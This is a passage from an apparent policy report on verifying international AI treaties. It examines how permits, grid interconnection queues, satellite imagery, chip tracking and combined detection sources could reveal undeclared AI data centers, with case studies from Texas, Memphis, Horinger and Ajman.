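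The 90 percent confidence interval for that figure is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000. Much of the uncertainty is about the chips. Cottier and Bye inferred their type and number from Huawei's estimated sales, and assumed a four-month lag between sale and use. They also used a cooling model that Epoch AI had checked partly against American records, such as the permit in Omaha. Public records in one country therefore make estimates of sites in another somewhat more reliable.

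According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, builders began clearing land at Horinger on 8 October 2023, after an official ceremony, and the first AI building was operating by 11 June 2025. Anyone who noticed the ceremony had 20 months of warning that data centers were coming.

The ceremony probably did not reveal which buildings were for AI. All three zones of the campus have nearly identical three-story buildings, but those in the North zone have far fewer cooling towers, so they are unlikely to contain powerful AI chips. Analysts could not have seen this difference until workers installed the equipment. The first AI building was structurally complete in February 2025, less than four months before it began operating.

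The official record for another building also came late. The local government announced that the building had passed its "completion acceptance filing" around 23 September 2026. Epoch AI assumes that installing servers takes about three months, so it expects the building to be operating by late December. This kind of filing is closer to the final "as-built" report under modified Code 3.1 than to a notice of plans.

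There is better warning of the next building, which was under construction in August 2026, will reportedly have room for 100,000 AI chips, and should open around February 2028. That is 18 months' notice and an approximate capacity, from a country that many would expect to reveal nothing. But this is one building on a flagship campus that Huawei and the local government have reasons to publicize, and a military site would probably be very different.

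### Laws that require or restrict disclosure

In July 2026, US Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill that would create a national reporting requirement for data centers. According to the law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), it would cover every data center with a power demand of 25 megawatts or more, whether or not the site is for AI. Owners would have to give two federal agencies estimates of a new site's electricity use, water use and backup power at least 180 days before it starts operating. The bill would also void non-disclosure agreements that prevented this reporting.

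Like the 180-day nuclear rule before 1992, this deadline can fall long after construction has started. In the earlier example, with the first chips in month 18, the report would be due around month 12, six months after ground-breaking. The bill also doesn't require any information about chips or computing capacity. The agencies would publish site data only once a year, so some estimates might not appear until the site had opened.

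The bill's penalties are small by the standards of the industry. A negligent failure to report could cost up to $50,000 a day. Over 180 days, the maximum would be $9 million, or about 0.3 percent of the cost of a 100-megawatt AI data center. King & Spalding thinks the bill is unlikely to pass in its current form before the end of this Congress, though its ideas may return in 2027.

The European Union collects more information but publishes less of it. Under rules adopted in 2024, data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power must report their energy and water use every year to a European database. The public sees only aggregated figures, and reporting begins only once a site is operating. Still, the rules show that governments can collect standard data from thousands of sites while keeping each owner's figures confidential, which is roughly what an AI inspectorate would need to do.

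### How much warning permits give

The estimates below combine these cases with the usual construction time of 12 to 18 months. The American estimate assumes that a builder files its first application three to six months before breaking ground.

| Site | Public record | Warning before the site operates |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary new site in the United States | Rezoning or permit application | 15 to 24 months |
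| Colossus in Memphis | Application for an air permit | None, since it came about five months after launch |
| Ordinary new site in England | Planning application | 15 to 22 months |
| Horinger, first AI building | Official ceremony | 20 months |
| Horinger, building due in December 2026 | Completion filing | About 3 months |

For ordinary projects in open countries, permits give nearly as much warning as a planning-stage notice would. They give the least warning of fast conversions that use temporary power, which also leave inspectors the least time. Public records can reveal that a large campus is planned in China, but they are too patchy to show that a list of sites there is complete.

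A treaty could require states to publish permits, and environmental law has precedents for this. The Aarhus Convention of 1998 requires its parties to inform the public early about decisions on certain projects, including combustion plants with a heat input of 50 megawatts or more. Under the Espoo Convention of 1991, a state that plans a project likely to cause significant harm across a border must notify the affected state no later than it informs its own public. The EU and the United Kingdom belong to both conventions, but the United States and China belong to neither.

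Full publication of permits would be hard to get. China has little reason to let its rivals read its building plans, and site layouts raise the same security concerns in permits as in notices. In the United States, counties and states hold most of the files, and the federal government has limited power to give them orders. It would be easier to put the duty on the builder, as Warner's bill does, and have the government pass copies to the inspectorate without publishing them.

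Such a rule should also cover exemptions. At Southaven, a duty to hand over permits would have produced nothing in July 2025, because the regulator had decided by letter that no permit was needed. If the treaty had covered that letter and the consultant's emails, inspectors would have known about the turbines days before the first ones arrived. Each planning-stage notice could also list the project's permit numbers and all the companies that applied for them. This would add almost no work for the builder, and inspectors could compare what the builder told the treaty body with what it told the county.

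## Grid connection requests as early warning

A large data center needs more electricity than most utilities can supply at short notice, so its developer usually has to request a grid connection long before the site opens. The request includes how much power the site will need, which building permits often leave out. These requests are limited as an early warning because developers never build most of the sites they request power for, and utilities keep most of the details confidential.

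### How a large load gets connected

A large load is a customer whose demand is big enough to need its own grid study. The developer applies to the local utility, which owns the lines. A grid operator, which balances supply and demand across a region, then checks the effect on the wider network. The times below are rough figures for the United States.

| Step | What happens | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
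| Request | The developer gives a location, a maximum demand and a start date | Weeks |
| Deposit | The developer pays for a study and shows that it controls the land | Weeks to months |
| Study | Engineers model whether existing lines and power plants can serve the site | 6 to 12 months, or longer if they have to repeat it |
| Agreement | The developer signs a contract and posts security for the cost of the connection | 1 to 6 months |
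| Construction | The utility builds a substation and any new lines | 1 to 3 years for a substation, often 5 or more for a long line |
| Energization | The utility switches on the supply, usually in stages | Months to years to reach full demand |

The study is the step most likely to go wrong, because each study is based on an assumed set of other projects. If a neighboring site gets approval first, it may take the spare capacity that the study relied on. In a chart prepared for a legislative hearing, ERCOT (2026), which operates most of the Texas grid, shows a project going through three studies in a row, with each new one invalidating the last.

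Texas is now replacing these individual studies with a joint one, called Batch Zero, for sites of 75 megawatts or more. Developers had to submit their technical data by 10 July 2026, and ERCOT is due to finish the study by 9 April 2027. According to *ERCOT Update* (Vegas, 2026), each project will receive a power allocation for every year from 2028 to 2032. A developer that met the July deadline and depends on an allocation will therefore wait at least about 18 months for electricity, as long as many data centers take to build.

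Those yearly allocations would be very useful to an inspectorate because, unlike a planned opening date, they limit how large a site can become by a given year, unless the owner generates its own power.

### Public and confidential queues

An interconnection queue is the list of projects waiting for a grid connection. Texas has one for power plants and another for large loads, and they are almost the same size. At the end of June 2026, ERCOT had 1,949 active requests from generators, totaling 463 gigawatts. Requests for large loads totaled about 474 gigawatts.

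The public can see far more of the generator queue than of the large-load queue. ERCOT publishes a monthly report that lists individual power plants with their fuel, county and planned opening date. For large loads it publishes totals, sometimes broken down by utility or opening year. lli-radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*, an unofficial tracker, describes slide presentations with such totals as the only public record. Commercial secrecy probably explains much of the difference, since a customer's future demand can reveal its business plans.

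PJM, the grid operator for 13 mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states and Washington, D.C., learns about planned data centers even less directly. Developers apply to local utilities, which tell PJM about the large additions they expect so that it can include them in its forecast. In January 2025, PJM forecast that peak demand would rise by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, with 30 of those coming from data centers. A foreign analyst could learn from the forecast which utilities expect the most growth, but not which sites would cause it.

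The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates interstate transmission, could make these procedures more uniform. In October 2025 the US energy secretary directed it to consider common rules for loads above 20 megawatts, including study deposits and penalties for withdrawing. Most of Texas is outside the commission's authority over transmission, so a national rule would probably not cover the largest known queue.

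Great Britain has a similar backlog. Its demand queue grew from 41 gigawatts in November 2024 to 125 gigawatts in June 2025, nearly three times the country's peak demand. The British system operator also publishes a register of power plants waiting to connect, but most public information about the demand queue consists of totals.

### The size of the Texas queue

Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* reported that the queue grew from 63 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 226 gigawatts in November 2025. By June 2026 it had reached 474 gigawatts. Vegas, ERCOT's chief executive, attributes about 90 percent of that to data centers.

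Nobody expects developers to build all of this. The total is more than five times the ERCOT grid's record peak demand of 85.5 gigawatts (ERCOT, 2026). The data center share alone is over 20 times the combined capacity of the sites in Epoch AI's database. Henry's *Large Load Update* reports that 80 projects already exceeded 1 gigawatt each when the queue had just passed 200 gigawatts. Even Amazon's New Carlisle site has barely reached 1 gigawatt.

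Very little of the requested load is operating. ERCOT (2026) had approved 8.9 gigawatts for energization by June, or 1.9 percent of the queue, and the approved sites drew a combined peak of about 4 gigawatts that month. Developers requested more than half of the queued load within the past year and could not have finished those sites yet, so a similar figure that lli-radar calls a "0.9% funnel from request to reality" is misleading as a success rate.

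ERCOT's first sorting of the requests for Batch Zero is more informative. The figures are preliminary and date from 28 July 2026.

| Status | Requests | Gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Base load: existing studies support the full request | 150 | 65 |
| Eligible, but ERCOT had not yet decided how to treat it | 49 | 25 |
| Eligible for a share of whatever the grid can supply | 127 | 114 |
| Excluded because the developer sent no dynamic model | 47 | 20 |
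| Excluded because it had no qualifying study | 315 | 274 |

A dynamic model is a computer simulation of how a site's equipment would react to a disturbance on the grid. Developers need detailed engineering to produce one, so requiring one removes some projects that exist mainly on paper.

The categories add up to 498 gigawatts, slightly more than the June total, and almost 60 percent of that comes from requests that ERCOT excluded. The requests without a qualifying study average 870 megawatts, twice the average for base load. The least advanced projects therefore inflate the total because they are both more numerous and larger. Some of them may still go ahead in a later batch.

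### Duplicate requests and Senate Bill 6

A developer that wants one data center may ask several utilities for power and build wherever it can connect first. Each utility sees only the request it received, and the grid operator may not realize that the requests are for the same project, particularly if the developer files them through different companies.

Texas Senate Bill 6, enacted in June 2025, requires developers seeking a grid connection for 75 megawatts or more to tell the utility about any substantially similar request elsewhere in the state that, if successful, would lead them to change, delay or withdraw this one. They must also pay study fees, prove that they control the site, and provide evidence of financial commitment. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* reports that AEP Texas, one of the state's main utilities, already asks for similar evidence,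 including a list of overlapping requests.

The rule on duplicates relies on honest answers and covers only requests within the state. A developer choosing between Texas and Ohio could truthfully report no other request in Texas. Countries in an international agreement could ask developers to list the alternative sites they are considering in every member country. This would help inspectors recognize when, for example, three notices in three countries concern a single project.

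Deposits reduce the number of speculative requests, but they are small compared with the cost of a data center. To enter Batch Zero, a developer must post $50,000 per megawatt in security. For a 100-megawatt site that is $5 million, or about 0.2 percent of the cost of building it. A deposit of that size would deter a land speculator with little money, but a large cloud company could easily afford several requests.

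ERCOT plans to check a sample of developers by asking for purchase orders, land agreements, construction contracts and agreements with the site's future users, which are harder to produce for a project that does not exist. Inspectors would need much the same records to confirm that a project had triggered a treaty's notice requirement.

Texas went further in August 2026, when Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center in the queue. A project that does not disclose its ownership, finances, water use and effect on the community could lose access to the grid (Patel, 2026, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*). Regulators are also to examine plans for on-site power and the type of cooling. ERCOT was preparing to survey more than 400 data centers by mid-September (Weber, 2026, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*) and aims to complete the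 audit in December.

The Texas audit may be the closest existing trial of a planning-stage declaration for data centers. For hundreds of sites, it covers most of the items a first notice under a treaty would contain, and developers take its penalty seriously. But the information goes to a domestic regulator, and companies might resist much harder if they knew a foreign government would read it.

The delay is a drawback of this approach. Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December* reports that the first 300 projects, nine-tenths of them data centers, cannot move forward until mid-December. ERCOT still plans to deliver the study results in April, according to Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT*.

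### From requests to expected capacity

ERCOT has had trouble turning requests into a forecast. In April 2026, its standard method forecast 368 gigawatts of demand by 2032. ERCOT (2026) acknowledges that few people in the industry considered this figure credible. It offered the state's utility commission two ways to correct the forecast. One would have reduced the requests based on how much of the load developers had promised in the past actually appeared. The commission chose the other, which counts only the base load in Batch Zero.

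An earlier forecast gives some idea of how large the reduction should be. Utilities had reported 208 gigawatts of total demand for 2030, based on contracts and on letters in which company officers vouched for expected load. ERCOT cut this to 138 gigawatts. Ascend Analytics estimated 120 gigawatts in *Texas Hits New Peak Demand Record, but Supply Constraints will Limit Growth*, assuming delays and a 55.4 percent success rate for proposed loads.

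All three totals include existing customers. If those account for about 85 gigawatts, the utilities expected 123 gigawatts of new demand, ERCOT 53 and Ascend 35. ERCOT's figure is about 43 percent of the utilities' figure, and Ascend's is about 28 percent. The utilities' new demand came from requests backed by a contract or an officer's letter, so the share for the whole queue should be lower.

A simple formula can apply the same reasoning to the current queue:

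E = Q × s × (1 − d) × b × u

Here E is the expected new demand, Q is the queue total, s is the share of the queue that comes from data centers, d is the share of data center requests that duplicate another, b is the share of distinct data center projects that developers build, and u is the share of the requested power that a finished site uses.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queue total | 474 GW | 474 GW | 474 GW |
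| Data centers only (90%) | 427 GW | 427 GW | 427 GW |
| After removing duplicates (60%, 40%, 20%) | 171 GW | 256 GW | 341 GW |
| After withdrawals (10%, 25%, 55% built) | 17 GW | 64 GW | 188 GW |
| Power actually used (45%, 60%, 75%) | 8 GW | 38 GW | 141 GW |

The duplicate rates are guesses, since there is no reliable public count for Texas. The other assumptions have slightly more support. The high case uses Ascend's success rate, and the low case assumes that finished sites use about the same share of their power as ERCOT's approved sites did in June. The low-case assumption is probably too pessimistic, because many of those sites were still filling up.

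The middle case leaves 8 percent of the original total, and the high case is 18 times the low one. Developers build 64 gigawatts in the middle case, which is close to the 65 gigawatts of base load, but this is partly a coincidence because base load includes some sites that already operate. From the queue total alone, an analyst could conclude that Texas will add a lot of computing capacity, but that is already obvious from the construction sites.

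The problem is similar for individual projects. Suppose 100 of the 688 requests eventually produce an operating site. An inspectorate that treated every request as a planned data center would have about six false alarms for each real site. If it considered only the 326 requests eligible for Batch Zero, and these included 90 of the real sites, it would have fewer than three false alarms for each real site but would miss the other ten.

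Duplicate requests are less harmful than other false alarms if the developer links them. Three requests for the same project then show that one data center is coming and give three places to watch, instead of looking like three separate data centers.

### The substations in Memphis

Memphis Light, Gas and Water, the city's public utility, released more information than usual about the power supply to xAI's first Colossus site. It upgraded an existing substation to provide 50 megawatts from August 2024. A new substation would later add 150 megawatts, and xAI subsequently asked for 150 more.

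If the grid supplied 50 of the 150 megawatts that the utility expected Colossus to draw, the other 100 had to come from another source. The turbines that the NAACP counted there in August could supply almost exactly that much. An inspector who compared the utility's two figures would have had good reason to look for turbines, even without an air permit to go by.

The utility's figure alone would have badly understated the site's power demand. After xAI doubled the site to 200,000 chips, it probably needed roughly 300 megawatts, but the first substation supplied only 50. The Tennessee Valley Authority generates the city's power, and its board must approve connections above 100 megawatts. The board approved xAI's request for 150 megawatts in November 2024, about three months after the site opened, and the substation for that supply began operating in May 2025.

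The utility's figures were eventually a good guide to the size of the site, since the two requests of 150 megawatts add up to about what 200,000 chips would need. But the data center had been running for months by the time of the grid connection, so in this case the connection only confirmed that it existed.

### Power that bypasses the queue

Behind-the-meter power comes from generators on the site, usually gas turbines or engines, and does not pass through the public grid. It appeals to developers who face a long wait for a grid connection. ERCOT acknowledges that developers can now build some large loads faster than it can study and approve the lines to serve them.

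A site with no grid connection does not have to enter a queue. A site that takes part of its power from the grid does, but its request may understate its size. For example, a 1-gigawatt data center with 800 megawatts of on-site turbines might ask the utility for only 200 megawatts. An agreement should therefore require developers to report the facility's total demand along with the grid request. Answers to the Texas audit's questions about on-site generation would also reveal that total.

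Existing rules cover some on-site power. ERCOT's large-load process has applied since 2022 to sites that share a location with an existing or planned power plant, according to its *Large Load Interconnection Process Q&A* (2025). If a new plant also connects to the grid, it appears in the public generator queue with its capacity and county. New Project Media's *ERCOT large-load requests climb to 438 GW* counted 17 new gas plants that applied within 60 days in the spring of 2026. Some may be for data centers, though most new gas plants could equally serve the general market.

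Orders for generating equipment could also reveal planned data centers. A few manufacturers, led by GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, make most of the world's large gas turbines, and buyers often reserve them years ahead. A treaty could have these companies report orders from data center developers. A record of new orders would miss part of the supply, because smaller turbines, piston engines and fuel cells come from more suppliers, and a company in a hurry can lease equipment, as xAI did.

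A large gas supply is harder to disguise because it requires a substantial pipeline. At 40 percent efficiency, generating 1 gigawatt of electricity takes about 2.5 gigawatts of heat, or some 200 million cubic feet of gas a day. In the United States, a new interstate pipeline needs federal approval and most of the application is public, but a line within a single state may need much less paperwork. At the Stargate site in New Mexico, the builders' trouble with pipeline approval was one of the clearest public signs of delay.

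A data center next to an existing gas field or pipeline could avoid most of this. Inspectors would then depend on air permits or satellite images of the generators. The grid connection queue, like permits, therefore gives the least warning about the developers who build fastest.

### Grid records in China and the Gulf

China appears to have no public queue of large loads comparable to the Texas totals. Two state-owned companies, State Grid and China Southern Power Grid, run most of the country's network, and a third, Inner Mongolia Power, serves western Inner Mongolia, including Huawei's Horinger campus. The government could probably compile a queue with little trouble by asking these three companies for the planned demand of every large data center.

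Outsiders have only partial information about planned grid connections in China. Chinese grid companies publish tenders for transformers and substation construction, and local governments sometimes announce new lines for industrial parks. A tender can show a substation's capacity and rough location well before the substation opens. It rarely shows how much of that capacity is for AI, and one substation may serve several data centers as well as factories.

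The Gulf states have even fewer organizations to ask. State-controlled companies plan most of the power supply in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, and the largest data centers are often government-backed projects. Their sponsors publicize headline figures, such as the 5 gigawatts planned for the AI campus in Abu Dhabi, but not individual connection requests. A government in this position could report accurately within days, but it could also leave out a site without any independent utility or regulator noticing.

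### Reporting by grid operators under a treaty

A treaty could require each government to order its grid operators to report. The Texas audit suggests this is practical. ERCOT already collects each site's location, planned demand and schedule, and the state added questions about ownership and on-site power within weeks.

The 75-megawatt threshold in Texas is too high for most of the proposed AI agreements. A site just below it could have almost 75,000 H100-equivalents, well above the level at which Aguirre's proposal would ban a cluster. It would reach a training limit of 10²⁷ operations in about five months at the speed assumed in the MIRI draft.

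A threshold of 20 megawatts would be better. The energy secretary's proposal to the federal regulator uses that figure, and it is close to the planned power at which a builder might have to give notice. A site that size would need about 19 months to reach the same limit. A much lower threshold would bring in thousands of ordinary customers and sites that need no special study. As with notices, the operator should count all the connections at one site together.

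Grid operators should report individual projects once the developer has signed a connection agreement or posted security for construction, and give only totals for earlier requests. Even signed contracts overstate how much load will connect on time. AEP Texas alone has contracts for 41 gigawatts of new load by 2030, almost half the record peak demand on the ERCOT grid. But an inspectorate could compare a list of contracts with the developers' own notices and ask about any site that appears in only one of the two.

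Governments could also use the grid connection to enforce the duty to notify. A utility would not supply power to a data center above 20 megawatts until the developer proved it had filed its notice, much as Texas threatens to refuse power to projects that do not answer its audit. This would give private developers a strong reason to file on time, without requiring a vote by an international body. It would not affect sites that generate all their own power, or sites that a government wanted to hide, because the government could order its own utility to supply them.

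## Finding sites that were never declared

A government that wants a secret data center can supply it with power, so other states would have to find the site themselves. A duty to give early notice leaves them with less to prove and fewer sites to suspect, but it only helps with sites large enough to see.

### What a missing notice proves

Rivals who accuse a state of breaking a limit on training have to show what a cluster computed, which is very hard to do from outside. If states must declare data centers at the planning stage, rivals have to show only that one above the threshold is under construction and undeclared. As at Fordow, they would not have to prove what the builder intended it for.

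The state could still deny that the building is a data center. An unfinished server hall looks much like an unfinished warehouse, so the agreement needs to include a right to visit as well as a duty to declare. Baker and colleagues point out that if a state refuses to cooperate, other parties could presume it is hiding a real violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, and that an agreement could also make the refusal a procedural violation. A state that refused to let inspectors into a supposed warehouse would then commit a second breach, in addition to failing to declare the site.

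A missing notice is weak evidence of bad intent if honest builders often file late. Suppose a country is building 201 large data centers, one of which its owner is deliberately not declaring, and analysts can see every site. If the owners of the other 200 file 98 percent of their notices on time, only four of those sites and the secret one remain undeclared, so analysts have five sites to investigate instead of 201. If the owners file only 90 percent on time, analysts have 21 to investigate. Penalizing late notices, even when the delay is harmless, would therefore help analysts find the secret site.

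### How large a site has to be

Analysts recognize a large data center from above mainly by its cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten compared the equipment that sites of three sizes would need with what stands on ordinary American commercial buildings:

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling equipment | How common it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Rows of cooling towers or large chiller plants | Cooling towers: 43% of buildings above 18,500 square meters, 3% of smaller ones |
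| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Central chillers: 3% of buildings |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Packaged air conditioners | 43% of buildings |

The largest of these sites fits in about 2,000 square meters, and a row of tall cooling towers is unusual beside a building that small. Such towers are economic only above 5 to 10 megawatts, so they don't help identify smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect data centers above 10 megawatts and may miss smaller ones.

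The percentages are weaker evidence for this conclusion than they seem. Central chillers are also found on only 3 percent of buildings, yet Koopmanschap and Barten consider them unremarkable. The United States has millions of commercial buildings, so 3 percent is too many to investigate one by one. A 10-megawatt site stands out because its cooling plant is too big for the building, and an analyst has to look closely at each candidate to judge that. Some large sites may lack this clue. The Federation of American Scientists notes that certain Amazon designs show no clear cooling equipment from above.

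The direct evidence for the 10-megawatt limit is a single test of an open-source program that Joshua Clymer wrote to recognize data centers in satellite images. The program found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. Those four were 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts, so the real limit could lie anywhere between 3.2 and 10. The test also included very few small sites. A program that caught half of all small sites would still miss all four about 6 percent of the time.

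The result for larger sites has other weaknesses. Clymer could test the program only on known data centers, which are probably easier to spot than hidden ones. A perfect detection rate also does not account for false alarms. If a program scanned a million industrial buildings and wrongly flagged one in 1,000, analysts would have 1,000 false leads to check. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that one study can show that detection is possible at 10 megawatts but cannot establish the smallest detectable site. They also acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better.

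Power records have similar limits. Unlike most commercial buildings, data centers draw a steady load day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. The US Energy Information Administration identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of about 10,300 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each. A utility can easily notice a steady load of 10 megawatts, but the load alone does not show that the customer is running AI.

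All these estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a state does try to hide one, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the larger ones would be difficult to conceal. At the speed assumed in the MIRI draft, a site at the top of that range could perform 10²⁷ operations in about four months, and one at the bottom in about three years.

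Sales data limit how much capacity could be hidden but do not show where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures showing that analysts had traced 78 percent of the world's AI chips to an owner but only 15 percent to a particular site.

A notice threshold of about 20 megawatts fits these limits fairly well, because satellites can usually detect a site that size unless the builder makes an effort to hide it.

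### Watching a site go up

A data center at Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, shows what satellites can add to a company's own account. Khazna Data Centers is building a 100-megawatt site there for AI. The Federation of American Scientists compared its announcements with satellite images:

| Date | Company's announcement | What images show |
|---|---|---|
| 3 May 2024 | None | Two construction clearings with vehicles and materials |
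| 15 October 2024 | Work has begun and the site will operate by the third quarter of 2025 | Disturbed ground and the outline of the site, one day earlier |
| 21 April 2025 | The "steel structures" are complete and the first phase is due in December 2026 | Unfinished foundations, 18 days earlier |
| 22 August 2025 | None | A metal framework that is still incomplete at one end |

The first image predates the announcement by more than five months, but nothing in it marks the place as a data center, and the Federation's analyst already knew where to look. Anyone searching in May 2024 without that knowledge would have had to distinguish these clearings from every other building site in the Emirates.

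The later images are more useful because they can be used to correct the company's claims. Khazna's expected opening slipped by about 15 months between its two announcements, and the images support the later date. A rival that believed the first announcement would have expected the computing capacity more than a year too early. The Federation acknowledges that the claim about steel may be partly a matter of definition, since Khazna may have meant something other than the visible framework.

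Construction is easier to see than operation because it changes a large area of ground in a familiar order. Builders clear the site, lay foundations, put up a steel frame, add the roof and walls, and install the cooling and electrical equipment. Images of open foundations can suggest how many rows of computers a hall will hold. After the site opens, little changes outside except the cars in the parking lot.

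The equipment that identifies a building as a data center arrives near the end of this sequence, so analysts may see the building for months before they know what it is. A right to ask about the site and visit it would be most valuable during those months.

The Federation doubts that satellite images are suited to finding data centers from scratch, even very large ones. This doesn't necessarily contradict Koopmanschap and Barten, because recognizing a data center in a given image is much easier than deciding which images to examine. The free images used to confirm the work at Ajman have pixels 10 meters across, so Ajman's planned 100,000 square meters cover about 1,000 pixels, while a 2,000-square-meter building covers 20. Commercial images start at roughly $15 per square kilometer, so imaging a country the size of China once would cost at least $144 million. A large government could afford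 that, and has its own satellites, but a small treaty body would have to rely on tips to decide where to look.

Thermal cameras might make working data centers easier to see. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can distinguish heat sources about 3.5 meters apart. The Federation suggests testing whether such images show the warm roofs and chillers of working data centers.

### Underwater and underground sites

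A data center on the seabed would be very hard to see once finished. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* examines whether a state could hide 100,000 H100-equivalents this way. Such a cluster would draw 150 to 200 megawatts, over 600 times as much as the module Microsoft tested off Orkney between 2018 and 2020.

Power and cooling would be manageable, but repairs would be a serious problem. When Meta trained a model on 16,384 H100s, the cluster had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Many common faults require a technician to unplug or clean a part. A state could install a lot of spare equipment instead, but that would be expensive and slow.

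If the site did open, satellites would probably not find it. Optical cameras cannot see that deep, and in most coastal waters the heat would disperse before it warmed the surface noticeably. Underwater microphones might pick up the hum of the transformers from 5 to 20 kilometers away, but ships and wind farms make similar sounds.

Construction is much easier to detect. Only about 60 ships lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the power cables that a large site needs. Building the hulls would require skills like those used to build submarines. Some 14 to 17 countries have these skills, mostly in large shipyards that satellites can watch. Repair ships would also have to keep coming back. The main weakness is that a state could lay its cable before an agreement took effect, leaving no construction to see. This is another reason to make states declare existing sites as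 soon as they join.

According to the paper, a state that wants to hide a data center is more likely to choose an underground site or an ordinary industrial building than an underwater site, mainly because technicians can reach the equipment. Such sites may be easier to find once built, but their construction attracts less attention. This comparison is brief and not based on measurements, so it is weaker evidence than the rest of the study. Fordow offers some support, since images of digging there did not reveal the site's purpose.

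Koopmanschap and Barten add that seismic sensors can detect machinery underground, but someone has to place them near the site. The sensors can help confirm a suspicion but are no use for searching a whole country. Visible construction therefore helps most in finding large sites in the open, and less in finding the sites a state would choose if secrecy were its main concern.

### Tracking chips instead of buildings

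*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart, argues that inspectors should concentrate on chips because buildings are too easy to miss. A cluster of 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts, about as much as 5,500 American homes, which is probably too little to reveal it. More than 80 percent of data center electricity goes to work other than AI, so a rule about buildings would also cover many irrelevant sites, including some that run classified government networks. By contrast, fewer than 20 factories make the relevant chips.

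The case for tracking chips will probably get stronger as chips become more efficient. Scher and Thiergart estimate that computing per watt grows by about 60% a year. At that rate, the computing that takes 40 megawatts today would take less than 10 in three years, and satellites can't reliably detect a site that small.

The objection about irrelevant sites is easier to answer, because a duty to notify can be limited to buildings designed for large-scale computing. Chip tracking also misses the million or so existing chips with no traceable owner. Scher and Thiergart therefore seem right to advise monitoring both chips and buildings, since either a missing shipment or an undeclared building could reveal the same violation.

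Distributed training, in which clusters in different places share one training run, is a more serious problem for any rule about facilities. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 20 sites with 5,000 H100s each doing the work of one site with 100,000. None of the 20 would reach a 20-megawatt notification threshold, and each would be smaller than the sites satellites reliably detect. They argue that a government could easily afford this even if splitting the run made it 30 percent more expensive.

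Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, models much smaller sites. The results suggest that a developer could exceed every existing or proposed limit on training by using clusters that are each below every proposed monitoring threshold. The evidence is better for strict limits than for loose ones. The largest published run with these methods used 4.8 × 10²³ operations, about half the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴. A run of 10²⁶ would be about 200 times larger, and Rahman's estimates at that scale extrapolate from experiments that trained at most 16 copies of an AI model in parallel. In the model, hardware for 10²⁶ operations also costs over 2,000 times as much as hardware for 10²⁴.

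Notice of construction would not reveal a network of very small clusters, because they fit into existing buildings. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) proposes changing the chip register instead. The draft treaty already covered chips networked to work together, but inspectors who found one small group could not easily prove that it belonged to a larger network. The revised text also covers any cluster with more memory than 16 H100s. MIRI estimates that this nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier model and requires five times as many sites. Technicians would have to visit tens of thousands of sites, and some technicians might report what they saw.

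A rule about large buildings still has some effect on a state that wants to cheat. If it fears that others will find a large site, it has to give up the most efficient design and run a slower, more expensive operation that more people know about.

### Combining sources

Each method misses some sites, so inspectors need to know how likely it is that every method misses the same one. If source 1 has a chance p₁ of noticing a site before it opens, source 2 a chance p₂, and so on, and the sources are independent, then

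chance that all miss = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Suppose, for illustration, that satellite images, power records and whistleblowers each independently have a 50 percent chance of revealing a site. The chance that all three miss it is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 percent, so three methods that each miss half the sites would together find seven out of eight. A fourth source with the same chance would cut the chance of missing a site to about 6 percent.

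The multiplication works only if a failure by one source does not make failure by another more likely. In practice, failures often have a common cause. Suppose half of all violators are careless, and each source has a 90 percent chance of catching them. The other half are careful, and each source has only a 10 percent chance. Each source still catches half of all sites on average, but the chance that all three miss is now

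0.5 × 0.1³ + 0.5 × 0.9³ ≈ 0.365

or 36.5 percent, nearly three times the earlier figure. Careful violators escape 73 percent of the time, and a government with a secret AI program would probably be careful.

Some sources are less independent than they look. Epoch AI has mostly learned of data centers from companies and the press before examining satellite images, so the images confirmed sites but didn't add much to the chance of discovering them. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that Epoch AI is looking through more imagery to map new projects, which should make the images a more independent source. Whistleblower programs and interviews both depend on the people who work at a site, so a small, loyal staff would weaken both.

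Satellite images and power records work better together than separately. As Koopmanschap and Barten argue, a building may look ordinary but draw an unusual amount of power, or the reverse. But where the government controls the utility, foreign analysts may have no power records to compare with the images.

The same arithmetic works against a state that spreads its chips over many sites. If each of 20 sites has a 10 percent chance of discovery, the chance that other states find at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. This again assumes that the sites are independent, which they may not be. If all 20 rely on the same cover story, it may protect them all, but a single discovery could then expose the rest. Inspectors who find one undeclared site should therefore check what else the same builder and suppliers have worked on.
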